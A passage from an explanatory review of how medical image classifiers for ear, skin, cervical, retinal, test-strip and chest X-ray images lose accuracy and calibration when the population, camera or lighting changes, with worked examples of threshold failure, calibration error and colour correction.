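Xu, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, re-examined slightly different versions of the same three collections and did find that near-duplicate images affected scores on the simpler task. In the Chilean collection, 52 percent of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. AUC was 0.99 on those images and 0.88 to 0.93 on the others. A fair internal score for the Chilean networks would therefore have been below 1.00, and their real drop in performance on the other collections would have been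 smaller than the published one.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the networks needed to see the eardrum. They covered it with a black ellipse, trained new networks on the covered pictures and tested them on held-back pictures covered the same way. With the largest ellipse, which hid almost everything, AUC was still 0.93–0.97 in Chile and 0.91–0.95 in Ohio. In Turkey it fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.45–0.59, about what guessing would give.

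Classifiers could thus separate normal from abnormal ears in the Chile and Ohio images using something other than the eardrum. Near-duplicate images explain part of this in Chile. The Ohio images included few duplicates, but pictures of abnormal ears often showed part of the eardrum close up, while pictures of normal ears usually showed all of it. One group of 117 similar-looking images contained only normal ears, and another group of 90 contained mostly ears with fluid.

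### A high external AUC from a shared shortcut

The most worrying result came from a test with no neural network. Xu and colleagues reduced each picture to the standard deviation of its colour saturation, which measures how much the vividness of the colours varies across the picture, and used a simple statistical model to predict disease from that number alone.

The model fitted to the Chilean pictures had an AUC of 0.89 in Chile and 0.87 in Ohio. The model fitted to the Ohio pictures had an AUC of 0.86 in Ohio and 0.85 in Chile. On the Turkish pictures, both scored only 0.66. The full networks in the 2023 study showed almost the same pattern, with high AUCs when moved between Chile and Ohio and AUCs of 0.57 to 0.69 in Turkey.

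This doesn't prove that the networks relied on saturation. Disease can change the colour of an eardrum, so some of the variation may be a real sign of illness, although Xu and colleagues attribute it mainly to lighting and camera settings. But it undermines the reassuring interpretation of the Ohio networks' AUC in Chile. If they ranked Chilean ears by a colour difference that accompanied disease in both places, a new threshold would raise their accuracy in Chile without making them better at recognising disease. They would still fail at a clinic without that difference, as they did in Turkey.

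An external test is therefore good evidence only if the new site doesn't share the shortcuts the model learned at the old one. Two specialist clinics may well share them, for example if doctors in both photograph diseased ears more carefully than healthy ones.

### Different diseases under the same label

"Abnormal" covered a different mix of conditions in each country. The Chilean networks were trained on chronic inflammation but not on acute infection, which was common in the Turkish set. Their failure on that set could be due to the change in disease, otoscope or patients, or to the loss of a shortcut, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

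An unfamiliar disease isn't enough to explain it. The Chilean networks weren't trained on images of fluid behind the eardrum either, but they separated ears with fluid from normal ones in Ohio with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90. Habib and colleagues suggested that the networks had learned what a normal eardrum looks like. The saturation result suggests a less favorable explanation, and both may be partly right.

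The images in the collections were also cleaner than those taken in daily practice. Habib and colleagues excluded ears in which wax or another object hid the eardrum. According to *Otitis media detection using tympanic membrane images*, the makers of the Turkish collection had already removed pictures affected by poor light or a shaking hand.

When the team pooled the three collections, accuracy rose to 90–92 percent and AUC to 0.96. This was another internal test, because a random split put images from all three places in both the training and test sets. It shows that one network can learn all three collections, but it doesn't show how well that network would do in a fourth place.

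In *Confidence-guided integration of otoscopy videos and tympanometry for middle ear disease diagnosis*, Lu, Langefeld and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 597 videos from a children's hospital, used 105 videos from a second centre to choose the final version, and tested it on 104 adult ears at a third. The network chose among seven categories, six of which occurred in the test. It classified 63 percent of the ears correctly (confidence interval 54 to 72 percent) and missed all 20 retracted eardrums, which are drawn inwards by low pressure.

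Lu and colleagues then added tympanometry, which measures how the eardrum responds to changes in air pressure. They used the tympanometry result in place of the network's answer when the network's confidence was low, and accuracy rose to 82 percent. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the confidence cutoff that worked best on the same 104 ears, as they acknowledge.

### From the dermoscope to the phone

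In October 2026, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues published *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, which tested a skin-lesion classifier on phone photographs. They trained a network on 11,259 images from two collections, mostly taken through a dermoscope, along with the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion. The network classified each lesion as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and usually less dangerous skin cancer), an ordinary mole or a benign keratosis (a harmless scaly growth). They froze the network and all its settings before the external test, which used 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil.

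The results are averages over five training runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four diagnoses.

| | Held-back images, same sources | Phone images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 66% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| AUC, average of four diagnoses | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma: AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Melanoma: sensitivity | 67% | 41% |
| Melanoma: specificity | 90% | 94% |
| Basal cell carcinoma: sensitivity | 79% | 65% |
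| Basal cell carcinoma: F1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For melanoma this looks like a threshold failure. The network ranked melanomas above other lesions just as reliably as before, but sensitivity fell by 26 points while specificity rose. With four diagnoses there is no single threshold, because the network picks the diagnosis with the highest score. On the phone images, it gave 43 percent of the melanomas a higher score for "mole" than for any other diagnosis. A service that checked only the AUC would not have noticed that the network now missed most melanomas.

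A classifier's F1 score can rise even when it misses more cancers. This happened with basal cell carcinoma, which made up 61 percent of the phone set but only 5 percent of the training collections. The network missed more of these cancers on phone images, but because they were so common there, the share of its basal cell carcinoma diagnoses that were correct rose from 74 to 96 percent, and its F1 score rose slightly.

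Moles made up 70 percent of the training collections but 18 percent of the phone set. To measure the effect of this difference, Shakir and colleagues drew 52 images of each diagnosis from both test sets, repeated this 10,000 times, and rescored the same predictions. The gap in macro-F1 shrank from 19 points to 15, so the different mix of diagnoses explains about a quarter of the original gap.

The remaining loss can't all be attributed to the phone, because the patients also differed and the label "benign keratosis" covered a wider range of growths in the larger training collection than in the phone set. Moving from a dermoscope to an ordinary phone picture is also a much bigger change than moving from one phone to another. The study is therefore a severe test, and its losses shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of switching to a new phone model.

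### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A tool can give the right diagnosis with the wrong probability. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into groups, or bins, by the network's stated confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If a network assigns about 90 percent confidence to 100 photographs and classifies about 70 of them correctly, that bin has a gap of 20 points. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins and is unreliable for small test sets.

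Calibration failure is closely related to threshold failure. Phone A in the clinic example raised every score, so it would also make every stated probability of illness too high, without changing the AUC.

In the skin study, the calibration error rose from 6 percent on the held-back images to 21 percent on the phone images. Shakir and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw scores by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. In a two-way choice, a raw score of 3 corresponds to a probability of 95 percent. With T = 2, the score becomes 1.5, which corresponds to 82 percent. The team used a separate constant for each diagnosis and fitted the constants on images from the original sources. The error fell to 3 percent on those sources and to 12 percent on the phone images, which was still higher than the 6 percent measured on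 the original sources before the correction.

This matters for a common safety measure, in which the tool decides only the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a specialist. Under the team's rule, the tool decided 32 percent of cases from the original sources and got 98 percent of those right. On the phone images, it decided 11.5 percent of cases and got 93 percent of those right. The rule prevented many errors, but it left almost nine in ten of the phone cases to the specialist.

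Conformal prediction, another safeguard, weakened too. It gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, with the length set so that the list should include the correct diagnosis a chosen share of the time. Shakir and colleagues chose 90 percent. The lists achieved this on the original sources, but on the phone images they included the correct diagnosis only 84 percent of the time, even though they were longer. The method's guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to set it up.

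Roschewitz and colleagues looked for corrections that work better under shift. They trained 420 networks and compared ten methods of adjusting the networks' probabilities after training. For a single network, the most effective change was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting the correction, at a ratio of about one to ten. This improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks. With the added pictures, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifts.

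The texture pictures probably work by making the network less confident in general, which suits unfamiliar images. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. Averaging the outputs of three networks improved calibration on both kinds of image. The texture pictures often harmed these averaged networks, and the best approach on shifted images was to correct each network separately before averaging. Starting from large pretrained models also helped.

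Most of these corrections don't change which diagnosis the network chooses, so they can make its confidence scores better reflect how often it is wrong without preventing any errors. A developer with photographs from only one phone also can't measure how much calibration to sacrifice on those photographs to improve it at a clinic whose images aren't yet available.

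## When the camera changes

Two phones photographing the same fingernail under the same lamp produce different pictures. A phone computes much of the picture after light reaches its sensor, and manufacturers do this differently. The invented clinic's network was trained on pictures from a single phone, so its training covered only one version of that processing.

### How a phone makes a picture

A lens a few millimetres wide focuses light onto the sensor, a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Small lenses slightly blur and darken the corners of the picture, and some lenses do this more than others.

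The cells measure brightness but not colour, so the manufacturer covers them with a grid of red, green and blue filters. Each cell then records one colour, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring cells (demosaicing), so two thirds of the colour values in a finished photograph are estimates. Noise-reduction software then smooths out random speckle and may also remove fine blood vessels from the image. According to *Challenges in paper-based fluorogenic optical sensing with smartphones*, this processing varies widely between brands and models, as do the colour filters and other physical features of the sensor.

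Sharpening makes edges stand out. A simple method compares each pixel with the average of its surroundings and exaggerates the difference. Suppose a row of pixels crossing the border of a lesion has brightness values of 100, 100, 100, 160, 160 and 160. The last pixel before the border is 20 below the average of itself and its two neighbours, and the first pixel after it is 20 above. If the software adds each difference to its pixel, the row becomes 100, 100, 80, 180, 160 and 160. The step at the border grows from 60 to 100, with a dark line on one side and a bright line on the other. *Quantitative Imaging with a Mobile Phone Microscope* shows such lines, called halos, in pictures of a test pattern from an HTC phone. A phone that sharpens less would give the same lesion a softer border.

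Tone mapping squeezes the range of brightness in a scene into the range a screen can show, which also changes colours. Suppose a nail bed reflects twice as much red light as green. If the phone raises each value to the power of 1/2.2, a common choice, the ratio of red to green in the file is 1.37. With a power of 1/1.8 it is 1.47, and the nail bed looks redder. Real phones also adapt the tone curve to the scene. *A calibration method for smartphone camera photophlethysmography*, a paper on measuring the pulse with a phone, warns that this could distort estimates of haemoglobin from photographs of the nail bed or inner eyelid. It recommends saving the unprocessed sensor data where the phone allows it.

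Finally, the phone compresses the picture, usually into a JPEG file. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely than the coarse detail. At the highest quality setting this does little visible harm, even though a picture of blood cells in the microscope study shrank from 15 to 1.7 megabytes. A messaging app may compress the picture again when a nurse sends it to a colleague.

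Most of these steps are software, so the manufacturer can change them in an update. The same phone could then start producing slightly different pictures. No published study seems to have measured how such an update affects a medical classifier, so this risk is inferred from how phones work. A clinic would also struggle to check for such a change. *Pocket MUSE*, which describes another phone-based microscope, notes that it is difficult to determine what processing a particular phone applies.

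### Traces of the camera in a network's features

People rarely notice these differences, but a network's output can depend on them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which simpler programs can use to classify the picture. They left the networks unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict from the features how each picture had been processed. With the best networks, the classifier identified the amount of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right 17 percent of the time for compression and 33 percent for the other two.

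The features also contained traces of the camera. The team blacked out the central 95 percent of each photograph, which removed almost all of the subject. With some networks, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer correctly more than 30 percent of the time. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11 percent of the time.

Such traces can make it harder for a network to match pictures by subject. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They then gave each network one photograph and used the features it computed to search for the other photograph of the same scene. One network almost always found the match when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera. Its success rate fell below 85 percent when they came from the same type of camera as the first photograph,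 because some wrong answers had features closer to the first photograph's than the match did.

The harm depends on how the traces relate to the categories. In another experiment, the team classified each test picture by finding the most similar training pictures. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all the training pictures had a different JPEG quality from the test picture. In the more sensitive networks, it fell much further when only the pictures in the correct category had a different quality, because pictures in the wrong categories then looked more similar to the test picture.

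A clinic could create this second situation by photographing referred patients with a new phone and healthy volunteers with an old one. Using one phone for everyone avoids this, but switching to a new phone can still cause errors by changing how the signs of disease look.

### Cervical photographs from a Samsung phone

Cervical cancer develops slowly from precancer, abnormal tissue that doctors can remove. In places without laboratories, health workers often look for precancer by applying dilute acetic acid to the cervix, which turns suspicious areas white. This method is unreliable, so researchers have trained neural networks to assess photographs of the cervix. Desai, Befano and colleagues warned in *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* (2021) that a network trained on images from one device tends to fit that device's pixel patterns and to work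 well only on its images. They knew of no network for cervical images that worked reliably across devices.

Some of the same researchers later measured the problem in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2024). They tested a network that they had developed from 17,013 images of 9,462 women, taken in five earlier studies with dedicated cervical cameras and digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) cameras. The network sorts images into three categories: normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. The new test set contained 1,669 images of 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand, all taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone.

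| Training images | Test images | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cameras | Original cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Original cameras | J8, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Original cameras plus J8 from five countries | J8, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 |

On the J8 pictures, the original network classified nobody as normal, although 204 of the 580 women were. The low AUCs show that it failed because it ranked the pictures poorly. Some of the loss in performance may have come from the detector that cropped each picture to the cervix before classification, because it was trained on the original cameras.

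The network's scores for repeat pictures of the same woman still agreed closely. A clinic that checked the network only by photographing each patient twice would have found little wrong with it.

Ahmed and colleagues then retrained the network with increasing numbers of J8 patients and tested each version on the same 230 J8 women. Both AUCs rose until they levelled off at about 0.9, and performance on the original cameras remained good. The team tried two mixtures of patients. The network needed fewer women with precancer or cancer when the team added two normal and two indeterminate women for each of them, which matters because such cases are the hardest to collect. These are some of the results with that mixture:

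| Women with precancer or cancer added | All women added | Assigned to a wrong category | Normal confused with precancer or cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 | 66% | 8% |
| 23 | 115 | 39% | 7% |
| 28 | 140 | 55% | 6% |
| 50 | 250 | 39% | 11% |
| 70 | 350 | 28% | 6% |

The share of women placed in the wrong category more than halved, but the improvement was uneven. Adding 140 women instead of 115 raised that share by 16 percentage points on the same test patients, so chance differences between training runs probably had a large effect. The worst errors, between normal and precancer or cancer, showed no clear decline. A poor network can avoid these errors by calling most women indeterminate, which makes the lack of a clear decline less alarming.

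### Was it the phone or the patients?

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that changing the device affects their network more than changing the country. They expect it to work in new countries without retraining, provided that its training included the local device. Their experiments support this only weakly.

The original images came from studies in the United States, Costa Rica and Europe. The first J8 test therefore changed the phone, the countries and the way of selecting patients at once. It also used only one new phone.

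The Bolivian test was meant to separate the effect of the phone from that of the country, but its two AUCs support different conclusions. For precancer or cancer, the AUC fell by 0.22 with the move to the J8, and training on J8 pictures from elsewhere brought it back to within 0.03 of the original. That fits the team's conclusion. For normal women, the AUC fell by 0.23 with the move, and in Bolivia it was still 0.18 below the original even after the network had trained on J8 pictures. Most of that loss could be due to the country or the choice of patients.

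Both figures are also imprecise. Only 15 of the 88 Bolivian women had precancer or cancer, so a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.65 to 0.93 for the AUC of 0.79. The interval for normal women is about 0.59 to 0.81, which includes the 0.65 that the original network scored across all six countries. The paper doesn't give the original network's result for Bolivia alone, so Bolivian women may have been easier to classify than the others.

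The countries also selected patients differently. Bolivia enrolled women who had tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection that causes most cervical cancer. Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand enrolled women with suspicious areas on visual inspection. In Brazil, all 154 women already had a biopsy showing precancer or cancer, and they made up 70 percent of such women in the J8 set. None of the 122 Kenyan women counted as normal.

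A woman's country alone is therefore a strong predictor of her diagnosis. A program that ignored the cervix and scored each woman by the share of women in her country who had precancer or cancer would have an AUC of 0.92 across the 580 women. A program that did the same for normal women would also reach 0.92. These figures are as high as the plateau after retraining, so the retrained networks could have got much of their improvement by recognising where a picture came from.

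There is some evidence against this. When the team plotted the original network's features, the J8 pictures formed a separate group, but the countries within that group overlapped. The features evidently differed less by country than by device. But the plot shows them before retraining, which could have increased the differences between countries. The Bolivian result is a better guide, because recognising the country couldn't help within Bolivia. The network tested there had trained on J8 pictures from 492 women, more than any version in the table, but its AUCs were 0.70 and 0.79 instead of 0.9. AUCs calculated separately for each country would show how much of the plateau reflects the ability to recognise disease.

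The original network clearly failed on the J8 patients. The study can't show how much of that failure would have occurred if the same women had been photographed with both cameras.

### From a Canon to a Nikon retinal camera

Retinal cameras are specialised machines that photograph the back of the eye, but switching between them raises the same questions. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) used a Brazilian collection of pictures from 8,524 patients at three eye centres in São Paulo. About 65 percent of the pictures came from a Canon CR-2 and the rest from a Nikon NF5050.

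The study used RETFound-Green, a foundation model, meaning a large network trained for general use, in this case on 75,000 retinal photographs. Tang kept this network frozen, so its weights never changed, and trained small classifiers on its features from the Canon pictures. The study covered 12 diagnostic tasks, five kinds of classifier and four image resolutions, and kept each patient's pictures in one part of the data. For each task, Tang chose the best combination using Canon pictures only, then tested it on held-back Canon pictures and on the Nikon pictures. The table shows six of the tasks:

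| Task | AUC on Canon | AUC on Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Macular oedema | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Myopic (short-sighted) eye | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Haemorrhage | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The same change of camera did not measurably worsen detection of diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that most retinal screening looks for, but the AUC for bleeding fell almost to chance. That drop is less certain than its size suggests, because the intervals, 0.67 to 0.89 on Canon and 0.45 to 0.72 on Nikon, overlap slightly. For hypertensive retinopathy, the damage caused by high blood pressure, the two intervals are far apart. Higher resolution didn't consistently help.

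Image quality could also be a cause. Specialists had rated 18.6 percent of the Nikon pictures as inadequate, compared with 8.8 percent of the Canon pictures. Focus was about equally good, and most of the difference came from pictures that didn't show the required part of the retina. Such pictures can miss a small haemorrhage. Diabetic retinopathy often leaves several signs in different places, which may explain why its AUC held up, though the study didn't test this. The two cameras were also used on different patients, so the severity of disease may have differed. Tang acknowledges that the data can't separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality.

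Tang reports that a refurbished Canon costs about twice as much as a refurbished Nikon. Poorer clinics may well get both the unfamiliar camera and the worse pictures. The good result for diabetic retinopathy may not hold for other cameras. Tang cites a 2022 study by Han and colleagues in which performance on this disease ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 across models of retinal camera.

### Networks that differ only by chance

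Even with a single camera and a fixed training procedure, developers can't fully control how their network will behave on another camera. Training starts from partly random weights. Many sets of weights fit the training pictures about equally well, and the random start influences which set training reaches. An internal test can't separate these sets if they all do equally well on pictures like those used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) popularized the term "underspecification" for this problem.

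That paper trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from the United States and India. The networks differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. On 3,712 test pictures from camera types in the training data, their AUCs were close together. On 287 pictures from a new camera type, the AUCs varied more, and the smaller number of pictures didn't easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. With the new camera, a predicted probability of 70 percent would have corresponded to different actual rates of disease depending on which network a clinic received.

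An experiment with everyday pictures in the same paper shows how large the effect can be. Fifty networks trained in the same way averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its rank on altered ones.

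Nobody seems to have repeated the retinal experiment on a larger scale with more cameras, but Tang's full results contain a similar pattern. In one task, models graded the severity of diabetic retinopathy and were scored on their agreement with the specialists, where 1 is perfect. At one resolution, two standard methods, gradient boosting and a support vector machine, scored 0.69 and 0.64 on Canon pictures. Their intervals overlap widely, so the Canon results hardly separate them. Tang's procedure selected gradient boosting because it did best on Canon pictures, but on Nikon pictures its score fell to 0.53 while the support vector machine's rose to 0.71.

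The comparison here is between two methods, while the 2020 experiment compared two random starts of the same one. In both cases, a developer with pictures from only one camera can't reliably pick the version that will work best on a new phone by choosing the one with the highest validation accuracy. Tang concludes that the choice of classifier matters less than the camera. That is true for hypertensive retinopathy, where every method got worse, but for grading diabetic retinopathy, whether there was any loss depended on the method.

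### Test strips and photographed X-rays

Some phone tools seem hardly affected by the camera. Lateral flow tests, such as home tests for COVID-19, show their result as coloured lines on a strip. In *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation*, Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read 17 types of strip for four diseases. They collected 22,576 pictures with more than 20 phone models, against light and dark backgrounds and under lamps of different colours. The user lines up the strip with an outline on the app's screen.

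For three types of COVID-19 strip, the team had pictures of the same strips from up to nine phones. They compared each phone's accuracy with the average for the other phones that had photographed the same strips, and found no significant effect of the phone for any type (p = 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47). This is a good design because only the picture differs between phones. But some comparisons may have used as few as five shared strips, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The researchers also withheld types of strip from training, but not phones, so the network had probably learned from other pictures taken with the same phones. The result is therefore only weak evidence of how the network would perform with a new phone.

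Changing the type of strip mattered more. On strip types absent from training, the average AUC for the first test line was 0.95, and it rose to 0.99 after training with 50 pictures of the new type. For the second test line, which only some strips have, it rose from 0.84 to 0.94. The network missed 30 percent of second lines on unfamiliar strips. Many were so faint that they hardly showed in the photographs, and the training set contained few examples.

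Chest X-rays can also be used to test the effect of the camera alone, by photographing an X-ray on a screen and comparing a model's results on the photograph and the original file. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) did this with 668 X-rays from 500 patients. It tested eight networks entered by different groups in a public competition, none of them adapted to photographs. The average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.871 to 0.855. By another measure of accuracy, all eight networks did significantly worse on the photographs, but five still performed about as well as radiologists who had read the original files.

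One physician took all the pictures, with instructions to hold the phone steady and centre the lungs. These conditions were favourable, although the physician had only five seconds for each picture. Some pictures still showed glare or moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen.

A second study found a much larger loss. In *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* (2021), Kuo, Tsai and colleagues trained a network on about 248,000 X-rays and tested it on 1,759 others, which three people had photographed on eight monitors with eight phones. The average AUC for six findings fell from 0.86 on the original files to 0.77 on the photographs. It rose back to 0.84 when the team trained the network on X-rays with simulated blur, glare, moiré and compression.

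The phone and monitor also affected results for individual X-rays. A physician photographed the same 202 X-rays under ten combinations of phone, monitor and lighting. The interval for agreement between the original network's results across the ten combinations was 0.39 to 0.77, where 1 means identical results. After training with simulated noise, the interval was 0.85 to 0.93.

Kuo and colleagues suggest that earlier work found small losses because it covered only five common findings. Their own table doesn't support this well, since the average AUC fell by about 0.10 even for those five. The larger losses could instead come from the networks, or from the greater variety of photographers, phones, monitors and angles, but the two studies differ in all of these ways, so the cause is unclear.

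### Why some tools lose so little

Models probably transfer better between cameras when the sign they detect is easy to see. A dark line on a white strip remains a dark line after any phone's sharpening and tone mapping, and the experts who labelled the strips did so by eye, so the lines were generally visible. Slight whitening of the cervix or a small spot of blood on the retina is easier to obscure. The test strip results fit this explanation, since performance was worst on faint second lines. The retinal results fit it less well, since performance fell sharply with some classifiers but not with others that used the same features.

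The variety of phones used in training is another likely reason. The training set included more than 20 phones, and several phones photographed each strip, so the traces a phone leaves in its images couldn't reliably predict the result. By contrast, the cervical network had trained on two families of camera, and the Canon classifiers on one camera. Framing may also help, because the strip app and the instructions to the X-ray photographer both kept the subject in the expected position.

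Part of the contrast, however, comes from the design of the tests. The strip and X-ray studies compared different pictures of the same subjects. The cervical and retinal studies also changed the patients, so their losses partly reflect differences in disease, selection and labelling. The loss of 0.22 in AUC on new patients with a new phone therefore shouldn't be attributed to the phone alone.

Accuracy can drop considerably even when the same people are photographed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades*, photographed the faces of 1,099 Koreans with a DSLR camera in a booth, with a tablet and with the participants' own phones. Networks trained on the DSLR pictures to grade eight signs of ageing, including wrinkles and pigmentation, matched the dermatologists' exact grade 51 percent of the time on DSLR pictures.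 Averaged over the eight signs, they matched it about 43 percent of the time on tablet pictures and 41 percent on phone pictures. These are cosmetic grades, not diagnoses, and the phone pictures were selfies, so the angle and lighting changed along with the camera. But the people and their correct grades stayed the same, so none of the loss can be due to a different population.

The invented clinic could measure the effect of a new phone in the same way, by photographing each patient with both phones. Suppose it does this with 100 new patients, and the tool is right about 85 of them with the old phone and 75 with the new one. The uncertainty in this difference depends on how many patients get a correct result with only one of the phones. If 14 do with only the old phone and 4 with only the new one, the standard error of the difference is √(14 + 4 − 10²/100) / 100, or 4.1 points. The loss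 is then 10 points, with an interval of about 2 to 18. If the clinic had instead photographed 100 patients with the old phone and 100 different patients with the new one, the interval would run from about −1 to 21. Even with twice as many patients, the clinic couldn't have ruled out that the phone made no difference.

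## When the light changes

Two phones can be compared fairly only under the same light, because changing the light alters the picture just as changing the sensor does. This matters most when colour is the sign of disease, as with the pallor of anaemia or the yellowing of the skin and the whites of the eyes in newborn jaundice. The yellow comes from a build-up of bilirubin, a product of the breakdown of red blood cells, and very high levels can cause permanent brain damage.

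### Lamp, tissue and sensor in one number

Outlaw, Nixon and colleagues (2020), in *Smartphone screening for neonatal jaundice via ambient-subtracted sclera chromaticity*, give the standard formula for the value a camera records at one pixel:

I_k = a ∫ E(λ) S(λ) Q_k(λ) dλ

λ is the wavelength and k is the red, green or blue channel. E is the light that the lamp emits at each wavelength, S is the share of it that the tissue reflects, and Q_k is the sensor's sensitivity in that channel. The factor a covers shading and the camera's optics. A doctor wants to know S, but the phone supplies only three sums, one for each channel. A low red value could mean pale tissue or a lamp that emits little red.

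An invented example shows the size of the problem. A warm lamp lights a healthy and an anaemic eyelid. Compared with daylight, it multiplies the red values by 1.15 and the blue values by 0.8, and leaves green unchanged. The red fraction is the red value divided by the sum of the red, green and blue values.

| | In daylight | Red fraction | Under the warm lamp | Red fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
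| Healthy eyelid | (180, 90, 85) | 0.51 | (207, 90, 68) | 0.57 |
| Anaemic eyelid | (170, 110, 100) | 0.45 | (196, 110, 80) | 0.51 |

A tool that flags everyone with a red fraction below 0.48 separates the anaemic patient from the healthy one in daylight but clears both under the lamp. If the clinic uses only the lamp, this is a threshold failure that raising the threshold to 0.54 fixes. If some patients sit by the window and others under the lamp, it is a ranking failure, because an anaemic patient under the lamp has the same red fraction as a healthy one in daylight.

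A network that uses all three channels might detect that the lamp has lowered the blue. But a different lamp, with factors of 1.06, 0.82 and 0.85, would make the anaemic eyelid read (180, 90, 85), the same as the healthy one in daylight. No calculation on the eyelid's colour alone could then tell them apart. The software needs a reference, such as an object or a light of known colour.

### How far real lamps move colours

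In *Spectral Optimization of Programmable LED Illumination for Smartphone-Based Colorimetric Biosensor Readout*, Serea, Donciu and Temneanu (2026) photographed a chart of 24 standard colours under 20 lamp settings, using one Samsung phone with fixed exposure and white balance. The average colour error ranged from 11.7 to 42.3, on a scale where the smallest difference people can see is about 2.3.

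Brightness explained 82 percent of the variation in error between settings, so a phone that adjusts its own exposure would avoid some of that error. But two settings that differed by less than 1 percent in brightness still differed by 37 percent in average error, and a longer exposure can't correct for the colour of a lamp.

Skin colour shifts in a similar way. In *Region-Specific Calibration Achieves Excellent Inter-Device Reliability for Smartphone Dermatology*, Kang and Kim (2025) analysed pictures of 965 Korean faces. Each face was photographed with a professional camera in a specially lit room, and with a tablet and a phone under the ceiling lights of a waiting room. Average redness was 17.9 with the professional camera and just over 10 with the other two. The average colour difference from the professional camera was 13.3 for the tablet and 10.6 for the phone. The tablet and the phone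 differed from each other by 7.4 even though they were used in the same room, so the lighting was probably not the only cause.

A linear correction, fitted on other people's faces from the same set-up, cut the differences to 3.5 for the tablet and 4.1 for the phone. That is a large improvement, but both are still above 2, which Kang and Kim give as the limit for clinical use. The correction also applies only to that waiting room's lighting, so a clinic with other lamps would have to fit its own.

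### What white balance assumes

A phone's automatic white balance is meant to remove the colour of the lamp. It estimates that colour from the picture and rescales the channels so that a white or grey object should get equal red, green and blue values. For the warm lamp, the right correction is to divide the channels by 1.15, 1.0 and 0.8, but the phone has only an estimate of those numbers.

The simplest way to guess the colour of the light, called grey-world correction, assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey. This is reasonable for a street but fails for a close-up. If an eyelid fills the frame, the method turns it grey, rescaling the anaemic eyelid from (170, 110, 100) to 127 in all three values and the healthy one to 118. The red fraction is then one third for both, so it no longer shows which eyelid is anaemic. Modern phones use more elaborate methods, but these also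 rely on the rest of the scene, so a yellow blanket could change the recorded colour of a baby's skin.

An app can avoid the phone's automatic white balance by saving raw files, which hold the sensor's values before white balance and compression. Raw files are also more reliable in strong light. In the brightest settings Serea and colleagues tested, many pixels in the JPEG files had hit the maximum value, which loses the true ratio between the color channels. The raw files of the same shots were almost unaffected.

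However, raw capture leaves the lamp's colour in the picture. Zhao, Vidwans and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of anemia in real-time using a smartphone camera processing conjunctival images*, tested a raw-format eyelid app on 426 emergency patients in Rhode Island, using an iPhone X in ordinary indoor light. The app detected anaemia in 54 percent of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 59 percent for labelling every patient as not anaemic. The limits of agreement, which contain about 95 percent of the differences between the app's haemoglobin readings and the laboratory's, were almost 5 grams per decilitre in either direction, and the patients' average haemoglobin was only 12.6.

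The app did much better on severe cases. Its AUC was 0.76 for any anaemia and 0.92 for haemoglobin below 7, a level at which doctors consider a transfusion. Extreme pallor may change the colours in a photo more than moving between indoor lamps does.

### Colour cards and flash subtraction

A colour card in the photograph provides a reference: printed patches of known colour. The software calculates the correction that restores the patches to their true values, then applies it to the skin. The method assumes that the card and the skin receive the same light and that the inks haven't faded. A shadow or glare on only one of them breaks the first assumption. Skin and ink can also match under one lamp and differ under another, so a correction that is perfect for the card may be slightly wrong for the baby's skin.

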